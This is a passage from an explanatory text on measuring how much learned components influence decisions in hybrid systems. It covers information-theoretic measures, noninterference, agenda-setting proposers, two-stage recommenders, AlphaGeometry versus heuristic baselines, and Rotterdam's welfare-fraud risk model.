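Analysts often try to correct for a shared input with *conditional* mutual information, which here measures how much the label helps predict the decision once the income is known. It is zero at both lenders because income determines the label. This makes the first lender's model appear to have no influence, even though its label determines the decision on every application.

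No calculation from the records alone can distinguish the two lenders. An analyst would have to know how the software works, or change some labels and see whether the decisions change. Real hybrid systems are prone to this problem because the model and the rules often use the same application form.

### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, represent a system as a diagram with an arrow from each part to every part it directly affects. To measure an arrow's strength, they imagine cutting it and giving the receiving part an independent random input, drawn in the same proportions as the sender's normal output. At the first lender, this would mean shuffling the labels among the applicants. Half would still get a good label, but the labels would be unrelated to the applicants who received them.

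The total index of variance uses the same kind of replacement. Janzing and colleagues, however, measure the result in bits, as the divergence between the system's behaviour before and after the cut:

strength of *X* → *Y* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*, *z*) log₂ [ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) / Σₓ′ *p*(*x*′) *p*(*y* | *x*′, *z*) ]

Here *X* is the sender, *Y* is the receiver and *Z* is the receiver's other inputs. The top of the fraction is the probability of a result in the real system, and the bottom is its probability after the cut. The formula gives the average number of extra bits needed to record the real results with a code designed for the cut system.

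At the first lender, the label determines every decision. After the shuffle, each actual decision has a probability of 1/2, so the model's *causal strength* is log₂ 2, or one bit. The second lender doesn't use the labels, so shuffling them changes nothing and the causal strength is zero.

Janzing and colleagues support their measure with five postulates:

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, deleting them must leave a diagram that still fits the statistical relationships between the parts.
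2. If one part affects another and the system contains nothing else, the strength of the arrow is their mutual information.
3. An arrow's strength depends only on how the receiver responds to its direct inputs and how often each combination of those inputs occurs.
4. An arrow is at least as strong as the conditional mutual information between sender and receiver, given the receiver's other inputs.
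5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

They call these conditions natural but do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy them.

### Exclusive-or and copying

Suppose a bank has a learned fraud model and a hand-written rule that each independently flag half of all payments. The bank investigates a payment if exactly one of them flags it (an *exclusive-or*). The model is therefore pivotal for every payment, because changing its output would change the decision.

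Yet several common measures give the model no influence. The chance of an investigation is 50% whether or not the model flags the payment, so the model's average effect, first-order index and mutual information with the decision are all zero. Janzing and colleagues reject average effects and explained variance for this reason. Their measure gives the model a strength of one bit, because the model's output determines the decision once the rule's output is known.

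The rule also has a strength of one bit, although the whole decision contains only one. Strengths can also add up to less than the total. If three identical copies of a model decide by majority vote, cutting off any one of them changes nothing, so each has zero strength, but cutting off all three removes a full bit. Causal strengths, like the effects of separate ablations, therefore need not add up to the total.

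For systems that change over time, researchers often use *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one part's past helps to predict another part's next state, beyond what the second part's own past predicts. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example where this measure fails. If two alerts, one set by a model and the other by a rule, start in opposite states and copy each other every night, both switch between on and off forever. Each alert's own history predicts its next state perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero even though each alert completely determines the other's next state.

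If each alert instead reversed its own state every night, neither would affect the other, but the log would be the same. An auditor with only the log could not distinguish the two systems.

When the alerts sometimes make copying errors, the log contains enough evidence to show that they are copying each other, but transfer entropy still misses nearly all of the influence. If each copy goes wrong 1% of the time, the formulas in *Quantifying Causal Influences* give a causal strength of 0.92 bits but a transfer entropy of only 0.06 bits.

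### Setting a value instead

Ay and Polani had already proposed a measure based on experiments, called *information flow*. The experimenter forces a component to take each of its usual values and calculates the mutual information between the forced value and the result. Other parts can be left free or held at fixed values. In the copying example, the flow is one bit, and it falls to zero if the alerts merely reverse themselves.

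The answer depends on which other parts the experimenter fixes. According to *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), isolating a direct flow requires fixing enough of these parts to block every indirect route. That works for the bank, where the fraud model's flow is one bit if the rule's output is fixed but zero if it can vary. It fails for the first lender, because fixing an applicant's income also fixes the label, so the flow from label to decision is zero. If income can vary, that flow is one bit. Neither fixing the other part nor letting it vary gives a sensible answer in both cases, but causal strength gives one bit in each.

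Causal strength can be misleading when effects cancel. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) discusses a birth control pill that directly raises the risk of blood clots but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes clots. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would leave the risk unchanged, and the information flow from pill to clots would rightly be zero. But the combined strength of the arrows could not be zero, because under the fifth postulate each arrow would then have zero strength too.

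Information flow is therefore better for predicting the overall effect of forcing a component's output, and causal strength is better for measuring how much the system relies on a particular connection. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the concern that an intervention disturbs the system and may not reveal how much information flows when nobody intervenes. It proposes a measure that avoids interventions and still has the properties Janzing and colleagues wanted.

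### The hiring example in bits

In the hiring example, an observer who knows nothing about the 100 applicants needs 6.64 bits to name the person who gets the job. If the observer first learns the module's shortlist, five equally likely people remain, and naming the person takes only log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The shortlist therefore supplies 4.32 bits, or 65% of the total, and the rules supply the rest.

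Suppose instead that the observer first learns how the 40 rules would rank all 100 applicants. The top-ranked person gets the job only if the module shortlists them, which has a 5% chance. The second-ranked person has a 4.8% chance, and the chance falls slowly down the ranking to zero for the bottom four. About 5.45 bits of uncertainty remain, so the rules have supplied only 1.20 bits, and the shortlist now supplies 82% of the total.

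| What the observer learns first | Supplied by the shortlist | Supplied by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The shortlist | 4.32 bits (65%) | 2.32 bits (35%) |
| The rules' ranking | 5.45 bits (82%) | 1.20 bits (18%) |

The Shapley value averages the two orders, which would give the module 74%. When the parts are independent, a part's causal strength equals the information it supplies when the observer learns it last. The module's causal strength is therefore 5.45 bits and the rules' is 2.32 bits. These are 82% and 35% of the total, so they add up to 117%.

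The independence assumption matters here too. If the module always shortlisted the five people whom the rules ranked highest, anyone who knew the ranking could name the winner without seeing the shortlist, so learning the shortlist last would add no information. But the shortlist's causal strength would still be 4.32 bits, because the top-ranked applicant would have only a 5% chance of appearing on a random shortlist.

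### What only the two parts together reveal

The module's two figures, 5.45 and 4.32 bits, differ by about 1.1 bits. Some information about the hire, called *synergy*, is available only when the shortlist and the ranking are combined. Liardi and colleagues illustrate this with two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it. Neither reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the whole message. Information that either source provides alone is called *redundancy*, as when both letters contain the same plain message.

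Williams and Beer proposed a way to separate the two in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). Their *partial information decomposition* splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four pieces: what both reveal separately, what only the first reveals, what only the second reveals, and what they reveal only in combination. For the hiring example, the pieces must satisfy three equations:

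- redundancy + unique to the shortlist = 4.32 bits
- redundancy + unique to the rules = 1.20 bits
- redundancy + both unique pieces + synergy = 6.64 bits

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so someone must also define redundancy. Williams and Beer defined it by taking the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each possible outcome and averaging over the outcomes. In the hiring example, that gives 1.2 bits of redundancy, even though the shortlist and the ranking are independent and might seem to have no information in common.

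| Piece | Redundancy set to zero | Williams and Beer's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Unique to the shortlist | 4.3 bits | 3.1 bits |
| Unique to the rules | 1.2 bits | 0 bits |
| Synergy | 1.1 bits | 2.3 bits |

By their definition, all the information the rules give about the hire when taken alone duplicates information from the shortlist. This is hard to accept, because the ranking and the shortlist give different information about the hire. Other researchers soon made the same objection with a simpler case. When the outcome consists of two independent coin tosses, the definition counts one bit as redundant, although neither toss gives any information about the other.

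Liardi and colleagues report that researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches without reaching a consensus. In an example from *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), four measures gave zero unique information for both sources, two others gave zero redundancy, and another gave a negative redundancy.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no decomposition can keep all three of the following basic properties of ordinary information. The first is that no piece is negative. The second is that renaming the outcomes, for instance by giving applicants numbers instead of names, doesn't change the pieces. The third is that the information about a two-part outcome equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second once the first is known.

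The company can avoid the dispute by publishing the amounts for both orders, since calculating them doesn't require a definition of redundancy. The 1.1-bit difference between them equals synergy minus redundancy, whichever definition is used.

### Actual and potential influence

Mutual information depends on how often a component produces each output. Janzing and colleagues contrast it with *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information possible if those frequencies could change while the rest of the system stayed the same. They describe mutual information as factual influence and channel capacity as potential influence.

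The fraud model gives every applicant a score of 0.2, so its scores have no mutual information with the lender's decisions. But among applicants whom the other rules would approve, the capacity from score to decision is one bit, because a score above the 0.3 threshold would turn an approval into a refusal.

In the hiring example, the module supplies 4.32 bits, the most it can without knowing how the rules will rank people. Suppose a fault then makes it ignore the last 50 applications and pick five people from the first 50. The observer's initial uncertainty falls to 5.64 bits, and the shortlist now supplies only 3.32 bits, although the module's capacity is still 4.32. The module's measured influence has dropped by one bit, even though 50 people have lost any chance of the job.

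Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity, partly because capacity can depend on rare inputs whose effects are hard to estimate from limited data. That reason is strong when the data come from patients or an economy, but weaker for software, where a lender, for example, can give a test copy of its system a score of 0.4 as often as it likes.

### Proving that a component has no influence

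An experiment can miss a rare case where a component matters. Computer security researchers have a stricter standard called *noninterference*. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of people who share a system. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does with certain commands affects what the other group sees.

One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands and running the system again leaves the second group's output unchanged. For a hybrid system, an auditor could treat the model as the first group and the decisions as what the second group sees. A proof of noninterference would then be equivalent to an ablation that covers every possible case. It would also rule out potential influence, because if removing the model's outputs never changes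 a decision, altering them can't change one either.

The lender that stores its model's label without using it should pass this test. A lender whose software contains the following instruction would fail:

*if the score is above 0.3, refuse; otherwise, approve*

The program never copies the score into the decision, so a tool that followed only copied data would find no connection between them. But anyone who sees the decision learns which side of 0.3 the score was on. That information passes through the *branch*, the point where the program chooses what to do next. Many hand-written rules use a model's score this way, so an analysis that ignores branches could miss most of the model's influence.

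A noninterference test can only pass or fail, and most learned components will fail it. McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, measure how much information can get through. They treat a running program like a network of pipes and calculate the maximum flow from its secret inputs to its public outputs, including flow through branches. The narrowest point limits the total. If a model's 32-bit score affects a loan decision only through one comparison with a threshold, at most one bit reaches the decision.

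This method works on large programs. MIT CSAIL's *Quantitative information flow measurement* describes tests on six real programs, three of which had more than 250,000 lines of code. Some kept their information secret in the runs examined, while others leaked too much, in one case because of a previously unknown bug. The limits apply only to the observed runs, so unlike a proof of noninterference, they cannot rule out a larger flow on other inputs.

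McCamant and Ernst wanted to know whether secrets leak out. An auditor of a hybrid system is more concerned with the opposite problem, how much untrusted information reaches outputs that people trust. Clarkson and Schneider call this *contamination*. The same mathematics applies to both leaks and contamination.

A simpler approach is to count the outcomes a component can produce. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) analyse programs to find the largest number of different outputs that changing a single input could produce. In their example, changing an angle could produce two outputs and changing a speed could produce three, so they conclude that speed has more influence. The count is coarse because it doesn't reflect how many cases an input affects. In the phone company's discount scheme, age and churn score would both get a count of two, because each can switch the discount on or off for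 at least one customer.

Even a complete proof covers only the system as described. Goguen and Meseguer say their approach can include manual steps, but they leave out anything people learn outside the system. A lender might prove that its software ignores the model's score, even though a clerk sees the score on another screen and takes it into account.

### Why bits do not measure stakes

Bits measure uncertainty, regardless of how important the decision is. If a lender approves half its applicants, a model that decides every loan supplies one bit per applicant. A model that chooses among 32 equally common letterhead designs supplies five, though applicants would surely care more about the loan decision.

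Rare decisions can look even less important. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, winning the lottery has a huge effect on how much a person spends, but the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero because almost nobody wins. If a bank's model alone decides which accounts to freeze, and it freezes one in 10,000, it supplies only 0.0015 bits per account. Someone who saw only that figure might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that nobody needed to check the model.

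Averaging is part of the problem. Schamberg and Coleman (2018) warn in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* that averages can hide rare events with a large influence, and they propose measuring the effect of particular values instead. For the customer whose account the model freezes, the probability of a freeze rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1, a difference of 13.3 bits.

How one measures that difference also matters. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) discusses a measure based on the change in entropy when someone sets a component's output. But entropy can stay the same while the likely decision reverses. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of applicants overall but 80% of those its model flags. The entropy is 0.72 bits in both groups, because an 80% chance of refusal is as uncertain as a 20% chance. The change in entropy is therefore zero,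 even though a flag makes refusal four times as likely. Schamberg and colleagues prefer to measure the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 1.2 bits in this example.

The number of bits does not measure how much harm a decision does. The divergence would also be 1.2 bits if the flag raised the chance of *approval* from 20% to 80%, and the 13.3 bits for the frozen account would be the same if the model had picked that customer to receive a prize. To compare the harm two components could do, an auditor would also need facts such as how much money the customer could not reach and how long it took to reopen the account.

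## Can a component that only proposes options decide the outcome?

*Candidate generation* means choosing which options the later stages of a system can consider. In the hiring example, this is the learned module's only task. The 40 rules pick the winner, but they have to pick from the module's shortlist of five people, and who wins can depend on which other four are on it. The company could still accurately say that the AI never chooses who gets the job.

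Suppose the rules would rank all 100 applicants from 1st to 100th. The applicant in place *r* gets the job if the other four people on the shortlist have fewer points. Since 100 − *r* people have fewer points, such a shortlist exists whenever 100 − *r* is at least 4, which is true for 1st through 96th place. The module can therefore get any of the top 96 applicants hired while the system follows every rule.

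If the module has to forward 50 of the 100 names, the person hired must have more points than the other 49 on the list, so only the top 51 applicants can get the job. In general, a module that forwards *k* of *n* names can bring about any one of *n* − *k* + 1 hires.

| Names passed on | Applicants the module could get hired | Chance that the 50th-ranked applicant wins if the other names are random |
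|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 99 | 51% |
| 5 | 96 | 6.1% |
| 10 | 91 | 0.14% |
| 50 | 51 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column gives the module's potential influence, and the last column shows why its actual influence may be much smaller. The module can get a mediocre applicant hired only if its choices reflect how the rules will rank the others. Rough information is enough for a list of five, because the 50th-ranked applicant is certain to win against any four from the bottom half of the ranking. For a list of 50, the module has to find 49 weaker applicants, and a few wrong guesses would let a stronger one win.

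Keeping someone out is much easier, because the module only has to omit the person's name. Even if it forwards 99 names out of 100, it can exclude any one applicant, including the one with the most points. A longer shortlist only reduces the number of people it can exclude at once.

### What limits a proposer

An absolute standard helps limit the module's influence because the rules can then reject the whole list. Suppose the company refuses anyone with fewer than 50 points and advertises again if nobody on the shortlist qualifies. If 30 applicants have at least 50 points, the module can get only one of those 30 hired. However, it can now also leave the job vacant by listing five people who fall short.

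A second source of candidates can be more effective. If a recruiter adds the person whom the rules rank 10th, nobody ranked lower can be hired, which leaves the module with 10 possible hires. Even adding one applicant at random reduces the number of hires the module can bring about from 96 to about 50 on average. Adding five reduces it to about 17, because the best of five random applicants ranks about 17th on average. These figures assume that the module receives the results of the draw before it makes its shortlist. If it has to choose first, it can guarantee even less.

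Adding names to the list never lowers the winner's points, because the rules still pick the highest total. But as with a random baseline, it risks letting through someone who is unsuitable in a way that no rule covers.

At the opposite extreme, the rules accept the first proposal that meets a minimum standard. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants meet the company's minimum requirements, and the module proposes one applicant at a time until the rules accept someone. The module can get any of the 60 hired without any information about the other 59. If it only ever proposes people who meet the requirements, an ablation would measure no influence from the rules, although they would still block the other 40 applicants if the module proposed them.

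### Take it or leave it

Political scientists have long studied proposers. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, consider an official who wants the largest possible budget and needs voters to approve it. The official knows what the voters want and makes a single proposal. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it in either direction.

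Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and every voter dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If the fallback is 80, the median voter will accept anything up to 120, which is equally far from 100, so the official proposes 120.

| Fallback budget | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 50 | 150 |
| 0 | 200 |

The voters make the final decision in every row, and their preferences stay the same. The official gets a larger budget only because the consequence of voting "no" gets worse. If two candidates competed for votes by proposing budgets, both would propose 100.

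Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that asks voters to pay for replacing a bridge, with the old bridge as the fallback if they refuse. The worse the old bridge is, the more money they approve for the new one, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge in every case where one was worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a budget that they all consider too high. The decisive voter also changes several times as the quality of the old bridge changes.

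The paper suggests testing the model on Oregon's school districts. The amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its 1916 tax base, increased by 6% a year, and in many districts that amount was zero. The model predicts that these districts would spend more than similar ones with a generous base. It also suggests that "zero-base budgeting", a reform meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their whole budget from nothing, could increase the budgets of essential agencies, because legislators would not dare leave those agencies with nothing. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the model to uncertain turnout and repeated votes.

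A hiring manager who can only accept or reject one recommended candidate is in a similar position. If rejection means leaving a hospital ward short of a nurse for three months, the manager will probably accept almost anyone qualified. Whatever a module's training favours can likewise affect the result more when the fallback is bad, even though the module has no budget to maximise. The company could limit that influence without changing the module by having a good alternative ready, such as the best candidate from last year's filter.

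### Deciding in rounds

The official's power in Romer and Rosenthal's model depends on being able to offer only one proposal. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) found that a person who controls a series of votes may have far more power over the outcome.

The result applies when a group decides by majority vote between pairs of options that differ in at least two respects, such as spending on schools and on roads. It also requires that no option can withstand a majority vote against every other. The summary *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* explains that all the options then belong to one voting cycle. Someone who knows the voters' preferences can therefore plan a sequence of votes from any starting point to virtually any outcome, provided that people vote honestly in each round.

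*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended this to a much wider range of preferences, requiring only that they be continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. The sequence can even end at an option that everyone likes less than some other option.

The same thing can happen with hand-written rules. Suppose a company compares two applicants at a time and keeps the one who is better on at least two of three criteria.

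| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
| Test score | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Ana |
| References | Cleo | Dev | Ana | Ben |

If a module first sends Ben and Cleo, Ben wins on experience and test score. The module then sends Ana, who beats Ben on experience and references, and finally Dev, who beats Ana on test score and references. Dev gets the job, although Cleo is better than Dev on all three criteria. Other sequences lead to Ana, Ben or Cleo being hired, so the module can get any of the four hired without leaving anyone out.

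This would not work on the 40 rules in the hiring example. They give each person a single total, so if Ana beats Ben and Ben beats Cleo, Ana must also beat Cleo, and the same person wins in whatever order they are compared. The module can therefore affect who wins only by leaving people out.

Real committees are probably harder to steer than the theorem might suggest. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that control of the agenda alone can determine a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but adds that nobody yet knew how wide that range was. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that a series of votes is much easier to move towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will usually end near the middle.

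### Recommending from a very large collection

Online platforms rely on candidate generation because they have too many items to examine closely. In a *two-stage recommender*, several fast programs called nominators each pick a few items from a collection that may contain billions. A slower and more accurate ranker then chooses what the user sees. YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest all used this design in 2021, when *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues) examined how the two stages affect each other.

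They measure how much worse a recommendation is than the best available one, and divide that loss between the stages:

total loss = (best item overall − best nominated item) + (best nominated item − item chosen)

The first bracket is the nominators' loss and the second is the ranker's. Suppose the best applicant in a hiring system is worth 90 points to the company, the best on the shortlist is worth 80 and the person hired is worth 78. The shortlist then accounts for 10 of the 12 points lost. Unlike the separate effects in an ablation, these two losses always add up to the total, because the formula measures each stage's loss from the best option still available when that stage runs. But like a comparison with a perfect oracle, the formula measures how much better each stage could do, not how much it influences the outcome.

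In an experiment based on Amazon product reviews, each nominator could use only part of the information available to the ranker. Most of the loss came from the nominators when there were few of them, but shifted to the ranker as their number grew. Adding nominators can make up for poor individual picks. About 10% of the options were tied for best, so ten nominators, each picking one option at random from a separate part of the collection, would include at least one of the best about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a good ranker could then find it.

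The ranker also affects what the nominators propose later, because they learn only from users' reactions to the items it showed. Hron and colleagues proved that two common ways of training nominators separately can leave the whole system no better than one that recommends items at random. In an earlier paper, *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (2020), they found that a method of trying out new items that is close to optimal in a single-stage system could keep making poor recommendations indefinitely in a two-stage one. These experiments used simple models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's platforms. The problem is more general, because testing a proposer on its own cannot show how well its proposals suit the stage that chooses among them.

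### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program, is probably the clearest example of a small learned contribution with a large effect. It proves geometry theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for top school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main parts.

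The first is a *symbolic engine*, a hand-written program that derives new facts from known ones. It applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" and solves equations about angles, lengths and ratios. It stops when it has proved the theorem or can derive no more facts. Many olympiad problems require an extra point or line that is not in the question, but the engine cannot add anything to the diagram.

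A language model supplies these additions to the figure. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with equal sides *AB* and *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. The engine gets stuck, so the model proposes adding *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. This divides the figure into two triangles with matching sides, and the engine can finish the proof. For harder problems, the model and the engine alternate for up to 16 rounds, and the program keeps the 512 most promising sets of additions at each stage.

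The model has 151 million parameters, which is very small for a language model, and it learned from proofs generated by the hand-written engine, without any human proofs. The researchers ran the engine on nearly a billion random starting configurations and collected 100 million different theorems with their proofs. About 9 million of the proofs used points that stating the theorem did not require, and the model learned to suggest such points.

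Trinh and Luong (2024) report in *AlphaGeometry*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, that its solution to the third problem of the 2015 IMO has 109 logical steps. The learned model contributed three added points, so it produced less than 3% of the solution, counted by steps.

The results look very different when measured by problems solved. On 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022, the engine alone solved 14 and the whole system solved 25. Removing the model loses 11 of the 25 solutions, or 44%. Removing the engine loses all 25, because the model's suggestions do not prove anything by themselves. The Shapley value, which averages what a component adds over the two orders in which the components can be added, gives the model 5.5 of the 25 problems, or 22%. All of these figures compare the model with having nothing in its place.

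AlphaGeometry's engine also shows how an absolute standard limits a proposer. The shortlisting module can get a weak applicant hired because the rules must choose the best of the applicants it shortlists, but a badly chosen point only leaves the engine without a proof. The model can affect whether the program finds a proof, but it should not be able to get a false theorem accepted, as long as the engine makes no mistakes.

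### The same task without a language model

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the model with a much simpler method in their program, HAGeo, which has no neural network. When its engine gets stuck, HAGeo adds up to six points, runs the engine again and, if that fails, starts over with a different set of points. It could make up to 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 IMO problems.

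In one version, HAGeo chose the points at random. In the main version, it favoured points with a special property in the diagram, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It could find these by calculating coordinates.

| What proposes the extra points | Engine | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AlphaGeometry's | 14 |
| GPT-4, a general language model | AlphaGeometry's | 15 |
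| Older hand-written heuristics | AlphaGeometry's | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | AlphaGeometry's | 25, or 24 after correction |
| Nothing | HAGeo's | 15 |
| Random choice | HAGeo's | 25 |
| HAGeo's heuristics | HAGeo's | 28 |

The correction concerns AlphaGeometry's published proof of the first problem of the 2020 IMO. Duan and colleagues found that one step assumed three points lay on a line, which the proof had not established. They suspect a programming error in the engine. A hand-written checker limits a proposer only to the extent that the checker is correct.

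The language model appears to be responsible for 10 or 11 solutions when the baseline has no proposed points. Its apparent contribution is zero or slightly negative when the baseline uses random points, and minus four when it uses HAGeo's heuristics. Proposing points clearly matters, since even random points raised the score of HAGeo's engine from 15 to 25. But the experiment gives no evidence that the proposals had to come from a learned component.

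This comparison does not show that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance, because the two systems have different engines. HAGeo's is about 20 times as fast, and it can handle two points that turn out to be the same, which AlphaGeometry's cannot. An experiment could isolate the model by putting random points into AlphaGeometry's engine, or the model's suggestions into HAGeo's, with the same number of attempts. The older heuristics come closest to such a test. They used AlphaGeometry's engine and similar computing power and solved 18 problems, but they followed rigid templates, so they were a weak baseline.

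Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that were harder on average than the 30 from the IMO. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them. Adding random points solved 204 with roughly as many engine runs, and HAGeo's heuristics solved 263. With four times as many attempts, random points solved 218 and HAGeo's heuristics solved 287. To fit the time limit on one 64-core machine, the researchers gave AlphaGeometry a much narrower search than in the original paper, so it would probably solve more than 177 with more computing power.

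Later systems with learned proposers have done better than the original, but their other parts improved too, which makes the model's contribution hard to isolate. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with larger models, a faster engine and several searches that share the facts they find. The system solved all 30 problems, only two more than HAGeo. On a fuller set of 50, its engine alone solved 16 and the whole system solved 42, so the other 26 solutions depended on added points.

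Those 26 solutions also depended on the search program, which people wrote. When the researchers turned off the search and used only the model's most likely suggestions, the system solved 2 of the 26. When they took 32 varied samples instead, still without a search, it solved 9. The search program is therefore a third part of the system, alongside the model and the engine, and the model needed it for most of its successes.

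In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) kept the engine the same and changed only the model. The engine solved 16 of the 30 problems alone, 17 with suggestions from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 with a smaller model they had trained for the task. This is better evidence that the training mattered, though they did not test random points. They also split the engine into its geometric rules and its algebra. Neither half solved any of the problems without the other, so all 16 of the engine's solutions depended on both.

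### Olympiad geometry in 2026

Programs without learned components remain competitive at this task. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists HAGeo, which has no learned component and runs on ordinary processors, alongside AlphaGeometry2 as performing at gold-medal level.

Language models no longer need a symbolic engine for the competition as a whole, which also includes algebra, number theory and combinatorics. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof, a companion system that writes proofs a computer can check, together finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level by writing whole proofs in ordinary language (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). Each scored 35 out of 42 points. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI to achieve a perfect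 score, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

This progress also changes how important AlphaGeometry's engine looks. When Trinh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write complete proofs for the 30 problems, it solved none. With GPT-4 as the baseline, the engine and its small model together accounted for all of AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions. A leading language model from 2026 would probably solve many of those problems alone, so with that model as the baseline, the engine and its small model would account for far fewer.

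## Can ordering or describing the options decide the outcome?

In the hiring example, the learned component's influence is easy to see because the shortlist omits 95 of the 100 names. But a learned component can also influence a decision without removing any options. It might choose the order in which someone considers them (*prioritisation*) or the words that describe them (*framing*).

### Queues

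Order matters most when nobody has time to consider every option. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 tax returns by risk and inspectors can open only the first 50. They judge each of those by a hand-written checklist, so rules decide every case they open, but the other 950 are never checked. If 100 of the 1,000 returns contain a serious error, 50 chosen at random would include about five of them. A perfect ranking would put 50 of them in the first 50 places, and the worst possible ranking would put none there.

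This queue works much like a shortlist of 50, except that the number of inspectors sets its length. In other queues, a low place only means a delay. If 60 cases arrive each week and staff can open 70, they eventually reach every case. If they can open only 50, the backlog grows by 10 a week. Staff would still reach every case if they worked in order of arrival, though the waits would keep getting longer, but if they worked in order of score, they might never reach some low-scoring cases.

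The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned score to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model, its code and its training data for the news organisation Lighthouse Reports. Between 2017 and 2021, the city ranked about 30,000 recipients by a risk score that the model calculated from 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It selected those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people on average. Some only had to provide documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

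According to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an official Dutch entry on the system, the model "does not determine whether someone is receiving benefits lawfully or unlawfully". A staff member decided that, and staff investigated each person the same way, however the city had selected them. The entry also gives the model's limited role as one reason the chance of bias was limited.

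However, equal treatment after selection doesn't make up for unequal selection. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups have made a small error, and investigators always find it. If the city investigates 9% of one group and 3% of the other, 0.9% of the first group and 0.3% of the second will lose money. People in the first group lose money three times as often, although both groups made errors at the same rate and the staff treated everyone they investigated alike.

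Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than selecting people at random. If a lottery would have found 100 people with incorrect benefits among the 1,000 it picked, that suggests the model would have found about 150. But a lottery would pick only about 33 of the model's 1,000 people, so replacing the model with a lottery would change about 97% of the names. A weak model can therefore have a large effect on who has to let investigators into their home, even if it only modestly changes how much fraud a city finds.

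Ranking can also hide errors in the ranking itself. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that Rotterdam's court of audit found the city had trained the model only on people it had already investigated. The city built a new model every year from the latest results. If one year's model wrongly gave a group low scores, staff would investigate few of its members, and the next year's data would contain little evidence of the mistake. The city has not used the model since early 2022. It tried to develop a better one but stopped because it could not rule out bias.

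### Hotels in random order

Many lists have no fixed cut-off, so a reader can look through every option. The effect of order is harder to measure in these lists because software usually puts the most suitable options first. If customers mostly book the hotel at the top, they may be choosing it because it is listed first or because it is a good hotel.

The travel site Expedia separated these explanations by showing some customers hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 searches made on the site in 2012 and 2013, about a third of them with a random order. In the randomly ordered searches, the click rate was 6.2 percentage points higher for the first five hotels than for hotels in 21st place or lower, after adjusting for price, stars and other differences. That is a large gap, since customers clicked on only about 4% of the hotels displayed. The advantage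 was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

Position made no measurable difference to whether a click led to a booking. About 7% of clicks did, and the rates for the first five places and the lowest places differed by only 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6. Hotels near the top got more bookings overall, but only because more people clicked on them.

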